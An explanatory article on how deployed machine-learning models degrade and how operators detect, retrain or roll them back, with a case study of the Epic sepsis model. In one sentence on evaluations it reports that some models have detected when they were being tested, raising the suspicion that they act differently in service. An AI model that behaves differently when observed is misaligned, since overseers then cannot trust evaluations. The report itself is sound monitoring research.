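# Detecting degradation in deployed AI models and rolling them back

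## How deployed models get worse and what operators can do

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function whose internal numbers, called weights, are set by fitting it to past examples. An organisation deploys a model when it starts using it on live cases, such as reading X-rays, pricing houses or answering customers' questions. A model that passed its tests at launch can later undergo *degradation*, a fall in the quality or safety of its outputs from any cause. Operators have to notice the degradation, find its cause and choose a remedy. One remedy is *rollback*, returning live traffic to an earlier version of the model, its prompt or its software.

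A deployed AI product has four parts, and a fault can enter at any of them. The first is the trained weights, a file that changes only when someone replaces it. The second is the *serving stack*, the hardware, compilers and routing software that run the weights for users. An error there can alter the model's outputs even when the weights are unchanged. The third part, for a language model, is the *harness*, the software that supplies prompts, tools and memory. For a simpler model, it is an ordinary application that turns the model's score into a decision. The fourth is the input data, which comes from patients, shoppers, sensors or other databases.

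Few monitoring systems cover all of this. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and industry sources and divides a deployed system slightly more finely, into five layers. None of the sources covered all five, and only eight covered four. The most common difficulty, which came up in 31 sources, was locating a fault after someone noticed its effects.

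### Three causes of decline

*Data drift* is a change in the inputs a model receives compared with those it was built on, and it can happen while the model itself stays the same. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a test of Google's system for reading mammograms (breast X-rays) in British screening clinics. The system would have recalled 6.3% of women for further tests based on images from an older Hologic machine, and 10.9% based on images from a newer Hologic machine.

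*Concept drift* is a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers, so that old patterns mislead. Suppose a fraud filter has learned that very small card payments are harmless, and thieves then start using them to test stolen cards. A two-dollar purchase looks the same as before but is now more likely to be fraud. After a data drift, earlier knowledge may still be valid, as *Tackling Virtual and Real Concept Drifts* (2021) points out, whereas concept drift makes some of it false. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) records "virtual drift" and "real drift" as other names for data drift and concept drift, and notes that some authors use "concept drift" only for gradual changes.

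Another cause is an update to the model itself. A *regression* is something a new version does worse than the version before it. A new language model might write better code than its predecessor but start every answer with a friendly sentence, which breaks a program that expects only data. Software engineers treat this risk as normal. Google's chapter *Canarying Releases* attributes most of the company's incidents to new program versions or new configuration. Hilton (2017), in *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, reports that Google's reliability engineers assume every release may contain a bug.

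The last cause is a change in the systems around the model. For example, if a hospital database switches a temperature field from Celsius to Fahrenheit, a model that expects 37 starts to receive 98.6. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025) calls this "unnatural" drift, which comes from a data or pipeline error, and distinguishes it from "natural" drift, which comes from users or markets. Both kinds shift the inputs, so they can look identical on a chart. But the right response to the temperature error is to repair the field, because retraining the model on Fahrenheit readings would build the mistake into it.

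### Why the decline is often silent

When ordinary software breaks, it tends to crash, time out or return an error code, which triggers an alarm. But a model will compute an output for almost any input of the right shape. The hospital model above would still produce a risk score for a patient with a temperature of "98.6", in the correct format and in the usual time. Naveed and colleagues write that a system can remain available and return technically valid responses while its accuracy, fairness or safety deteriorates.

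Averages can also hide failures, which often occur in one small part of the input space, such as one clinic or one language. According to *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, these failures don't show up in overall figures unless someone breaks the results down by subgroup. Language models are harder still to monitor because they can give different answers to the same question. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, give this variability as one reason why testing has to continue after release. Because a single bad answer is weak evidence of degradation, an operator needs many answers to distinguish a drop in quality from chance.

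### What operators can watch

The most direct way to detect degradation is to compare the model's predictions with what later happened. The weakness of this method is *label delay*, the time between a prediction and learning whether it was right. For a payment, the delay may be weeks. For breast screening, Kelly and colleagues allowed 39 months, because British women attend every three years and some cancers are found only at the next visit. Sometimes the operator never learns whether a prediction was right, because acting on it prevents the outcome. For example, if a fraud filter blocks a payment, nobody finds out whether the payment was honest.

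Operators can check input statistics immediately because they don't need to know the correct answers. They compare this week's inputs with a reference set and raise an alarm when the two differ by more than a set limit. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), an earlier review, warns that the shifts such checks find do not always affect performance. The checks can also miss harmful changes, since the thieves' two-dollar payments might leave the overall mix of payments almost unchanged. Operators can also track the model's outputs, such as the share of payments it flags, but a rise in flagged payments may just mean that fraud has increased. In practice, operators mostly monitor what is easy to measure. Input drift was among the properties monitored most often in the 94 sources reviewed by Naveed and colleagues, while only two of those sources monitored concept drift.

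User feedback (ratings, complaints, abandoned sessions) can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but it comes from the people who respond and reflects what they can judge. A patient can tell that a chatbot was rude but may not know that the dose it gave was wrong. Sales and other business figures are also imperfect signals because they change with seasons and market shifts as well as with the model's performance.

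An *evaluation* is a set of test tasks with a scoring rule, which an operator can run before release or repeat at any time after. There is no label delay, because the right answers, or at least the marking criteria, are fixed in advance. Evaluations miss whatever the test set leaves out. Rao and colleagues observe that pre-release evaluations take place mostly in controlled settings that cannot account for real use. They also observe that some models have detected when someone was evaluating them, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in service. An evaluation that runs the weights on a test machine will also miss faults in the machines that serve the public.

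Speed and error rates are the easiest signals to collect and the quickest to show a problem. Operators can use them to detect an overloaded server or a broken connection within minutes, but not to tell whether an answer is true.

Many monitoring products are on sale, but it is less certain how well monitoring works in practice. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 did not formally evaluate it, and nine had tested it in live production.

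### Limiting the damage from a new version

Unlike the other causes of decline, updates happen when the operator chooses, so the operator can test a new version before everyone depends on it.

In a *shadow deployment*, the new model runs on live inputs, but nobody sees or uses its outputs. Google calls this technique "teeing". Kelly and colleagues ran the mammography system this way at 12 London screening sites between November 2023 and February 2024. It read 9,266 women's images without influencing any decision about them. Because nobody sees the outputs, a shadow deployment will not show how doctors or customers behave once they start relying on the model.

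A *canary* is a small share of live traffic that operators send to a new version first, to see whether the version does harm. The operator compares the canary with the remaining traffic over the same hours. Google argues that comparing the whole service before and after the change is much riskier, because a Monday release might be compared with a weekend, when people use the service differently. The operator must also keep the two groups' figures separate, because combined figures can hide a serious fault. If a new version fails on 20% of requests but handles only 5% of traffic, the overall error rate rises by just one percentage point, which is easy to overlook.

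A *soak period* is a fixed wait at one stage of a rollout that gives slow faults time to appear. Amazon's *ensuring rollback safety during deployments* calls it a "bake period" and says it usually lasts a few days. That is too short to catch faults that can only be detected with labels that arrive 39 months later. Canaries, which compare the new version with the old one, may also miss a change in the world during the rollout, because both versions are exposed to it.

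In an incident, *time to detect* runs from the start of a fault to its recognition, and *time to restore* runs from recognition to normal service. Companies start measuring these intervals at different points, which makes their figures hard to compare. O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale* counts detection from the moment customers first feel the effect. GitLab's *Incident Metrics* measures recovery from the start of customer impact, so its target of under 30 minutes includes detection time. Mean recovery times across incidents are also poor guides for decisions, as Davidovič showed with simulations in *Incident Metrics in SRE*. Time to detect is harder to measure for a model that degrades slowly, because there may be no agreed moment when the fault began.

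### The responses and their limits

The possible responses run from routine maintenance to ending the service.

**Retraining** fits the weights again, usually on more recent examples. It is the natural response when the world has changed, and organisations may do it on a schedule or when a signal crosses a limit. It needs enough recent examples with known answers, which may not be available yet because of label delay. It does not repair faults in the serving stack, and the retrained model is a new version that can introduce its own regressions.

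**Changing a threshold or a prompt** does not change the model's weights. A threshold is the score above which the application acts, and the London trial shows how much it can affect recall rates. The team had set the thresholds on images from around 2016. Two weeks into the trial, the system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. Cancer outcomes from follow-up were not yet available, so the team used the recall rate as a stand-in. After the team raised the thresholds, the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, while the human readers' rate was 4.7% at both services. The first service met the aim of staying within two percentage points of the human reader, but the second was still more than five points away.

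The adjustment worked as far as it did because the model could still tell suspicious images from normal ones. On a standard measure of how well scores rank cancers above healthy cases, where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.98 on both the old images and the new. Changing a threshold only trades false alarms against missed cases, so it cannot repair a ranking that has decayed. Kelly and colleagues expect that substantial changes in imaging would call for retraining. A single threshold may also not suit every site. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested one commercial algorithm on three machines in a Swiss screening programme, comparing a general threshold with thresholds for each device. Editing a language model's prompt is similarly quick and similarly limited, since instructions cannot supply an ability that the weights lack.

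A **fallback** sends some requests to another, usually older, model or to a simple rule. It suits faults that are easy to detect, because something has to trigger the switch. The substitute must also be able to handle the extra requests. Amazon's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* describes an outage from around 2001. The company's website showed shipping times from a cache, a fast temporary store, and if the cache failed, the web servers would query the main database directly. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, every server queried the database at once, and the database locked up. This took down the whole site and Amazon's warehouses worldwide, which used the same database. Amazon now avoids fallbacks where it can and otherwise runs them constantly, so that they are tested before an emergency.

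**Rollback** is the obvious remedy for a bad update because it can restore service before anyone understands the fault. It does not help when the world has changed, because the old model faces the same conditions and has usually learned from even older data, though a returning seasonal pattern might be an exception. It also fails if the operator restores the wrong part, such as earlier weights when the fault is in the serving stack. Some updates make rollback impossible. In an example from Amazon, a new version starts to compress the data it stores, and the old version can no longer read the files. Amazon's solution is to split such a change into two releases. The first can read both formats but still writes the old one, and the second begins to write the new one only after the bake period. Engineers then rehearse the rollback in a test environment. Rollback also requires the old version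 to still exist, and routine cleanup can remove it. Uber's *Continuous Integration and Deployment for Machine Learning Online Serving and Models* reports that many older models received no traffic and slowed down restarts, so engineers automated the retirement of such models.

**Rolling forward** means repairing a fault by shipping a new version instead of returning to an old one. It may be the only choice when rollback is impossible or the old version has a security hole. But engineers have to diagnose the fault first, and users live with it in the meantime. Google warns that patching during an outage, without the option to roll back, will almost certainly prolong the harm.

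**Retirement** permanently removes a model from service, whether or not it has degraded. It prevents further bad outputs from that model but does not repair damage from earlier ones. It is a poor option when people depend on the model and no adequate replacement exists, because the task still has to be done.

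## When to retrain: studies of ageing models and of the engineers who run them

Operators who retrain too rarely leave an outdated model in service, but every retraining risks a regression, and retraining too often means paying for versions that are no better than the last.

### How fast models age

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, defined a model's age as the time since its last training and measured how errors grow with age. They used 32 datasets covering weather in Basel, waiting times at four hospital clinics, departure delays at 15 US airports and the prices of 11 US shares. They tested four standard types of model (a linear regression, two methods built from decision trees, and a neural network) on each dataset, giving 128 pairings of model and dataset.

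The researchers simulated 20,000 deployments. For each one, they picked a random date, trained a model on the year of data before it, and tested the model on data from a randomly chosen later date. They then divided the model's mean squared error (the average of its squared prediction errors) on the later data by its mean squared error at training time. A ratio of 1 means that the error has not changed since training, and a ratio of 2 means that it has doubled.

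Quality fell with age in 91% of the pairings of model and dataset. The decline was often gradual, but some models worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly. One neural network was accurate for a year before its errors climbed, while a linear regression stayed accurate on the same data. In other pairings the median error barely moved but the gap between the better and worse predictions widened, which an operator who watched only the median would have missed.

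The 91% is not a general failure rate. Vela and colleagues did not state how much worse a model had to get before they counted it as degraded. Of the 32 datasets, 26 covered airports or shares, so many of the pairings resemble each other. Every task was a numerical forecast. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI for examining tissue samples, warns readers not to take the figure as the share of pathology tools that will degrade.

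Vela and colleagues also argued that ageing is distinct from drift, because models declined even on data that looked stable. Their experiment probably cannot establish this. They excluded datasets in which the outcome changed abruptly, but gradual concept drift can still be present when the series of outcomes is smooth.

Later studies suggest that how fast a model ages depends heavily on the field. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) shows a widening gap between a model trained once, in January 2012, and one updated every month. *DRIFT* (2026) examined detectors of web domains generated by malicious software. Detectors trained on 2023 data began with fairly low error rates but degraded rapidly on data only one or two years newer. Because the algorithms that generate the domains keep changing, each retraining helps only for a limited time.

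Infrequent retraining does much less harm to forecasts of shop sales. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, compared ten retraining intervals on two sets of sales records, one from Walmart and one from 46 mostly online retailers. For most of the ten model types, the error of the main forecast rose by less than 5% even without retraining during the test year. Retraining monthly instead of weekly often cut computing time by 75%. On the online retailers' data, less frequent retraining gave more accurate forecasts. Demand was stable in both datasets, so the results may not apply where buying habits change suddenly.

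### How engineers choose an interval

*Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 18 engineers who ran models in fields from banking to self-driving cars. The engineers retrained their models at intervals ranging from an hour to a few months, and none reported a scientific method for choosing the interval. At one company a training job took three to four hours, so the engineers started the next job whenever the last one finished. Another team retrained every day so that a stale model could not do harm for longer than a day.

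Most of these engineers did not worry much about slow drift, because frequent retraining seemed to take care of it. Missing or corrupted data troubled them more, since it made performance drop sharply. They also complained about label delay. One engineer in finance received feedback at least two weeks late and sometimes not at all. (Zillow, which bought houses on the strength of price forecasts, had to wait until it resold them.)

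The researchers found some of the interviewees through their professional networks, and the engineers described their own work in 2021 and 2022. The interviews are good evidence of how teams chose their retraining intervals, but they can't show whether daily retraining kept the models accurate.

A larger survey suggests that diagnosis and repair were still slow a few years later. For *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Naveed, Grundy and colleagues surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries, about half of whom had three years' experience or less. While 77% monitored their models in service, about 40% needed at least three days, and in some cases more than a week, to find and fix a fault. In the 2026 review of 94 sources, Naveed and colleagues report that tools now automate much of the monitoring and alerting. People still do much of the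 work of setting up monitors, investigating alarms and deciding how to respond.

### Measuring a shift in the inputs

Operators who cannot wait for labels often watch the inputs instead. A common measure, which lenders use to check credit scores, is the *population stability index* (PSI). The operator divides a feature's values into bins and compares each bin's share of cases now with its share when the model was built. If *e* is the old share and *a* the new one, then

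PSI = Σ (a − e) · ln(a/e),

where the sum runs over all bins and ln is the natural logarithm. When a bin grows, both factors are positive, and when it shrinks, both are negative. Every change therefore adds to the total, and none cancel out.

Suppose a fraud team sorts card payments into four bands by size. Each band held 25% of payments when the team built its filter, but small payments have since become rarer and large ones more common.

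| Payment size | Old share (e) | New share (a) | a − e | ln(a/e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 25% | 15% | −0.10 | −0.511 | 0.051 |
| Second band | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third band | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest | 25% | 35% | 0.10 | 0.336 | 0.034 |
| **PSI** | | | | | **0.085** |

The result is below 0.1, the usual warning line. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) reports that values up to 0.25 are usually read in credit scoring as a small change and higher values as a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data quality in medical AI, puts the upper line at 0.2. These thresholds are rules of thumb that don't account for sample size, although chance moves the shares more in small samples. The index also becomes infinite when a bin is empty in one period and occupied in the other.

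A more serious weakness is that the index doesn't take the correct answers into account. Suppose, to simplify the fraud example, that all payments in the highest band are fraudulent and all others are honest. The filter flags the highest band and is always right. Then the thieves move to the lowest band, and honest customers take their place in the highest. Each band still holds 25% of payments, so the PSI is zero. But the filter now wrongly blocks a quarter of all payments and lets through another quarter that are fraudulent, so its accuracy has fallen from 100% to 50%.

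Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, produced the same kind of collapse in a simulation. Each input was ten random numbers whose distribution never changed, but halfway through 10,000 examples Dasari switched the rule that turned them into a yes-or-no answer. In calibration runs, the model was right about 76% of the time before the switch. A model that Dasari never retrained was right only 49% of the time after the switch, no better than chance.

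The PSI can also stay high while a model still performs well. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 2016 and 2017 visits to an Australian emergency department to predict which arriving patients would need admission. They tested it on each quarter from 2018 to 2023. The PSI for patients' main complaints was above 0.25 in all but one quarter, yet in 2018 the model performed about as well as retrained versions. Over the whole six years, it ranked patients by risk slightly better than it had in training (0.875 against 0.860, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance).

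The model's *calibration*, the match between predicted probabilities and actual rates, got worse. The hospital could add up the patients' probabilities to forecast how many beds it would need. The old model's forecasts were off by an average of 7.4 beds a day, compared with 4.0 when the researchers retrained every six months and 4.5 when they retrained every quarter. The difference between the two retraining intervals could be due to chance. The PSI was high almost throughout, so the hospital could not have used it to tell when the forecasts began to fail.

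### False alarms and alert fatigue

In a public set of 590,000 online payments, Dasari found that 190 of the 428 features had shifted according to a standard statistical test, but the shift did not consistently make fraud detection worse. An operator who retrained whenever features shifted would have spent money for no reliable gain.

Monitoring many features makes false alarms more likely. If a team runs 100 independent checks a day, and each has a 1% chance of going off by accident, at least one will go off on 63% of days. Engineers who keep receiving such alarms start to ignore them, which is known as *alert fatigue*, and may silence one that turns out to be real. One of the engineers whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action. Another worked on a team that put two people on each emergency shift, one of them to learn which alarms mattered.

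Raising the threshold reduces the noise but delays the response to real faults. A better filter requires evidence of harm as well as change. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, tested such a rule on loan data. After a moderate shift in the inputs, their system acted only if its probabilities had also become inaccurate, and then corrected them without refitting the model. It retrained only after a severe shift. The rule needs recent outcomes, so operators cannot use it until their labels arrive.

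### Schedule, trigger or continuous updates

Dasari used 3,933 simulated runs to compare three ways of keeping a model current: retraining on a fixed schedule, retraining when a trigger fired, and updating continuously. The trigger fired when recent errors passed a limit or when a statistical test called ADWIN detected a change in the error rate. Continuous updating adjusted the model's weights slightly after every labelled example. Each run allowed at most 5, 10 or 20 full retrainings, and the old model stayed in service while its replacement was being trained.

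The table gives average accuracy after the change in the simulated data, for models whose weights stayed fixed between retrainings.

| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Alternating change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error limit | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule did best against sudden and gradual changes, although it did not depend on the data. Random fluctuations set off the error limit, which used up at least two-thirds of its retrainings before the real change came. ADWIN left many of its allotted retrainings unused because a slow rise in errors rarely produced the sharp contrast needed to set it off. The triggers beat the schedule only when the data alternated between two patterns, and that lead was small enough to be due to chance.

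With continuous updating, accuracy on the same data was about 77% whether or not Dasari added full retrainings. The result is strong but covers a narrow case, in which the model was linear and received the correct label immediately after each prediction. A breast-screening programme that waits 39 months for its labels could not update its model this way. Continuous updating also leaves no fixed version to roll back to unless the operator saves copies. Vela and colleagues note that hospitals and other high-risk users have tended to avoid automatic retraining, partly because a model can lose what it learned earlier.

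The evidence on triggers is mixed. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021), Amazon's paper on its own monitoring product, reports a simulation in which retraining triggered by model error balanced cost and accuracy better than retraining on a fixed schedule. Rahman and Tabassum also favour triggers. On 1.35 million loans, their approach cost about 73% less than retraining every year and was only slightly worse at ranking borrowers by risk. But they chose the trigger's thresholds using the same nine years of data they tested it on, which a lender could not do in advance. They also assumed that retraining costs five times as much as correcting the model's probabilities.

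The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Dasari fixed the number of retrainings, so every false alarm used up one the model might need later, whereas Rahman and Tabassum counted the savings from retraining less. A schedule looks like the safer default for a team with noisy error figures and a fixed budget. A trigger is more attractive when each retraining is expensive and the team has enough history to set the threshold well.

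Whatever the policy, the interval between retrainings has to be longer than the time it takes to train and deploy a replacement. In one of Dasari's settings, a retraining was due every 500 steps but took 520 to complete, so the system skipped every other retraining.

### What the interval should cost

A simple calculation shows how an operator might set a schedule. It is an illustration and does not describe any company's practice. Suppose each retraining costs K and brings the loss from staleness back to zero, after which the daily loss grows by c each day. After t days the daily loss is ct, and over an interval of T days the losses add up to about cT²/2. Spreading both costs over the interval gives an average daily cost of

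K/T + cT/2.

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The sum is smallest where the two are equal, which gives

T = √(2K/c).

If a retraining costs $5,000 and the daily loss grows by $100 each day, the cheapest interval is √(2 × 5,000/100), or 10 days, at an average cost of $1,000 a day. Retraining weekly would cost about $1,064 a day, and every 20 days $1,250, so a rough estimate of the interval is good enough. If the loss grew four times as fast, the best interval would only halve, to five days. The formula assumes a steady decline, but some of the models that Vela and colleagues tested failed abruptly after performing well for a year.

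*When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) dropped that assumption. Its method uses the records of a few earlier models to forecast the accuracy of both the current model and a retrained one, then compares cautious estimates of the total cost of retraining and of waiting. On six of seven datasets, it achieved the lowest total cost of the methods compared, over a range of retraining prices. The exception was flight delays, where an earlier cost-based method from *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) did slightly better.

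Their results on Australian electricity prices show why the cost of retraining matters. The best possible plan, worked out with perfect knowledge of the future, was never to retrain when retraining was expensive and to retrain 5.6 times on average when it was cheap. The new method averaged 0.1 and 2.5 retrainings in the two cases. Because ADWIN ignores cost, it averaged one retraining in both, which was too many in the expensive case and too few in the cheap one.

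### When retraining makes things worse

Retraining can build other data errors into a model, just as it would the Fahrenheit readings. Several engineers whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed had seen labels accidentally reversed, so that a "yes" counted as a "no". In one case, an engineer's colleague noticed the error only by reading the code. The engineer thought that the mistake would have lowered accuracy only slightly in service, and that nobody would have found it there. The team that retrained daily also sometimes produced a bad model, and then rolled back to a different one.

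Recent data can also be accurate but too limited. Vela and colleagues trained the same neural network on three months of weather and on a full year. The three-month version had higher peaks of error, which came and went with the seasons. In Dasari's loan data, continuously updated models did slightly worse with scheduled retraining than without it (70.2% against 71.5%), because each full retraining used a small recent sample and temporarily lost what the models had learned from older data. Williams and colleagues kept all their old data, but their bed forecasts still got worse over the six years, possibly because the older visits outweighed recent changes.

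Deciding when to retrain is hardest when a model's predictions change the outcomes used to evaluate it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that warns doctors when a patient with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, is likely to develop low blood pressure. Such a model might flag 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop low blood pressure without treatment. If doctors treat them and prevent 30 of those cases, the records will show only 10, and the model will seem to have overestimated the risk.

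*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* reproduced this effect by simulating extra treatments in the data of a published hospital model. As doctors acted on more of the warnings and their treatments worked better, the model's measured accuracy fell significantly, although the model had not changed. A hospital that trusted these figures might retrain or abandon a working model.

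Retraining would turn the apparent fault into a real one. The new model would learn that patients like these rarely develop low blood pressure, because the warnings and the treatment had kept most of them safe. It would stop flagging them, and doctors might stop treating them early. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* describes this as updating away useful signals. The same could happen to any successful sepsis alarm, including the widely used one from the software company Epic. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes the same risk for a new version of a Scottish score that predicts emergency admissions. Family doctors could already see the previous version's scores and may have acted on them to keep patients out of hospital.

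A fraud team can get around the problem by letting a small random sample of suspicious payments through and seeing which turn out to be legitimate. A hospital cannot withhold treatment to get cleaner data, but it can record which patients received treatment after a warning, so that analysts do not mistake a prevented illness for a false alarm.

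## The Epic sepsis model: an alarm switched off when the patients changed

One in three patients who die in a US hospital has sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often cannot be sure early on that sepsis is developing. More than half of US hospitals and health systems used software from Epic Systems, which released a model in 2018 to warn doctors of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020, soon after its first COVID-19 patients arrived.

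### From a score to an alert

The first version of the model is a logistic regression, a formula that gives each fact in a patient's record a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that Epic built it on data from three healthcare organisations and that its inputs include antibiotic treatment. Every 15 to 20 minutes, the software recalculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient. Karandeep Singh, who headed the Michigan hospital's clinical AI committee, explained the score as the percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours (quoted in Piatek, *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*).

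Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and Michigan chose 6. If the probabilities are accurate, a patient who scores exactly 6 has a 6% chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours, so a hospital with this threshold accepts many false alarms to miss fewer cases. After an alert, a nurse or doctor decides whether to examine the patient again, order tests or start treatment.

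### The switch-off in April 2020

Within four weeks of the hospital's first COVID-19 admission, Michigan's nurses were reporting more sepsis alerts than they could manage, and the AI committee stopped the alerts. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in the letter *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, attribute this to *dataset shift*, a mismatch between the data used to build a model and the data it receives in use. Singh co-wrote the letter.

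The term covers both data drift and concept drift, and the pandemic probably caused both. Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Fever had been a sign of possible bacterial sepsis, but now it often came from a virus.

A rollback would not have helped, because any earlier version would also have been trained on patients without COVID-19. Retraining was hardly possible either, since the hospital had only a few weeks of COVID-19 cases. But the hospital could do without the alerts, because clinicians could still look for sepsis themselves. Michigan later resumed alerts from the first version, then moved to a second version in November 2024.

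Wong, Cao and colleagues measured how far the problem extended beyond Michigan in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021). They collected scores from four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020 and aligned the records by the date of the first COVID-19 case. They applied a threshold of 6 at all four systems and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
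|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Cancelled surgery can explain only part of this rise. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts spread over the 6,634 patients left three weeks after the first case would give a share of 14%. The actual share was 21%, and the number of alerts had risen by 43%, so the hospitalized patients must have changed too.

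A hospital could have spotted the change by counting alerts, which requires no labels. In the eight weeks before the first case, the share of patients with an alert stayed at 9% or 10%, so 15% would have stood out. If Michigan followed the average, an automatic warning could have reached the committee about a week before the nurses' complaints led to the model being switched off.

Most clinical drift is less conspicuous. Finlayson and colleagues describe changes that can mislead a model without any emergency. A routine update to the records software may redefine a variable, or a city hospital may take over rural clinics with different patients. Payment rules can also alter the labels. Hospitals recorded sepsis more often after payers began to reimburse it differently from other causes of death.

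*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* estimates the effect of slower drift on a different sepsis model, which researchers trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010. Among 100 patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, about 11 of whom would have sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than among 100 patients from the training period. Nurses might never notice a decline this gradual.

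### Had the model decayed, or was it always weak?

The 24-hospital study did not check which patients had sepsis, so the rise in alerts does not show that the model had become less accurate. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, since more than a quarter of hospitalised COVID-19 patients in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died. But even correct alerts might not have been much use, because many hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis.

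Another possibility is that the model had never worked well. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the Michigan hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. An external validation tests a model on patients whose data its maker didn't use. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of the stays.

The researchers used the *AUC* (area under the curve) to measure how well the scores ranked patients. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight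 flagged patients to find one case.

COVID-19 cannot explain this result, because the data end in October 2019. But the validation covers a single period, so it cannot show whether the model had declined since its release. The alert count shows a change over time but does not measure accuracy.

Kamran and colleagues examined 77,582 Michigan stays from October 2018 to December 2020, including the first months of the pandemic, and found an AUC of 0.62, almost the same as before. They also cite earlier work in which the model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19, despite a large difference in alerts. The pandemic most likely made a weak alarm go off much more often without greatly changing its ability to rank patients. However, because the AUC is pooled over 27 months, it may not reveal a few weeks in which the model ranked patients poorly.

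Singh attributed the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's to how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic relied on billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened. A model tested this way gets credit for recognising patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis. Kamran and colleagues measured this effect by changing which predictions they counted.

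| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before the criteria and any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test, which doctors use to assess sepsis. Before the first such order, the model ranked patients no better than chance. Part of the drop came from having less data early in a stay. A simple comparison model that used no information about clinicians' orders also got worse, but its AUC fell less, from 0.60 to 0.51. Much of the Epic model's apparent accuracy seems to have come from data that reflected doctors' existing suspicions.

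These results come from one hospital, probably a difficult one for the model. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the first version did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

### Epic's reply and the second version

Epic disputed the validation in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had tested a hypothetical setup without the tuning hospitals need to do before using the model. It also said their low threshold suited a rapid response team that wanted to check many patients, while a higher one would suit ordinary doctors and nurses.

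The objection to the threshold is weak. Michigan used a threshold of 6 in practice, which was within Epic's suggested range. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold.

Alerts might have helped the 183 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged and who had not received timely antibiotics, so Epic had a better point here. But staff would have had to check about 38 flagged stays for each of these patients.

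Evidence on whether the alerts speed up treatment is mixed. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes a study of the model in live use by Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues. Tarabichi argued that the Michigan validation had tested the model alone, and that it was more useful to ask how well a doctor could do with its help. Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found no reduction in the time to antibiotics.

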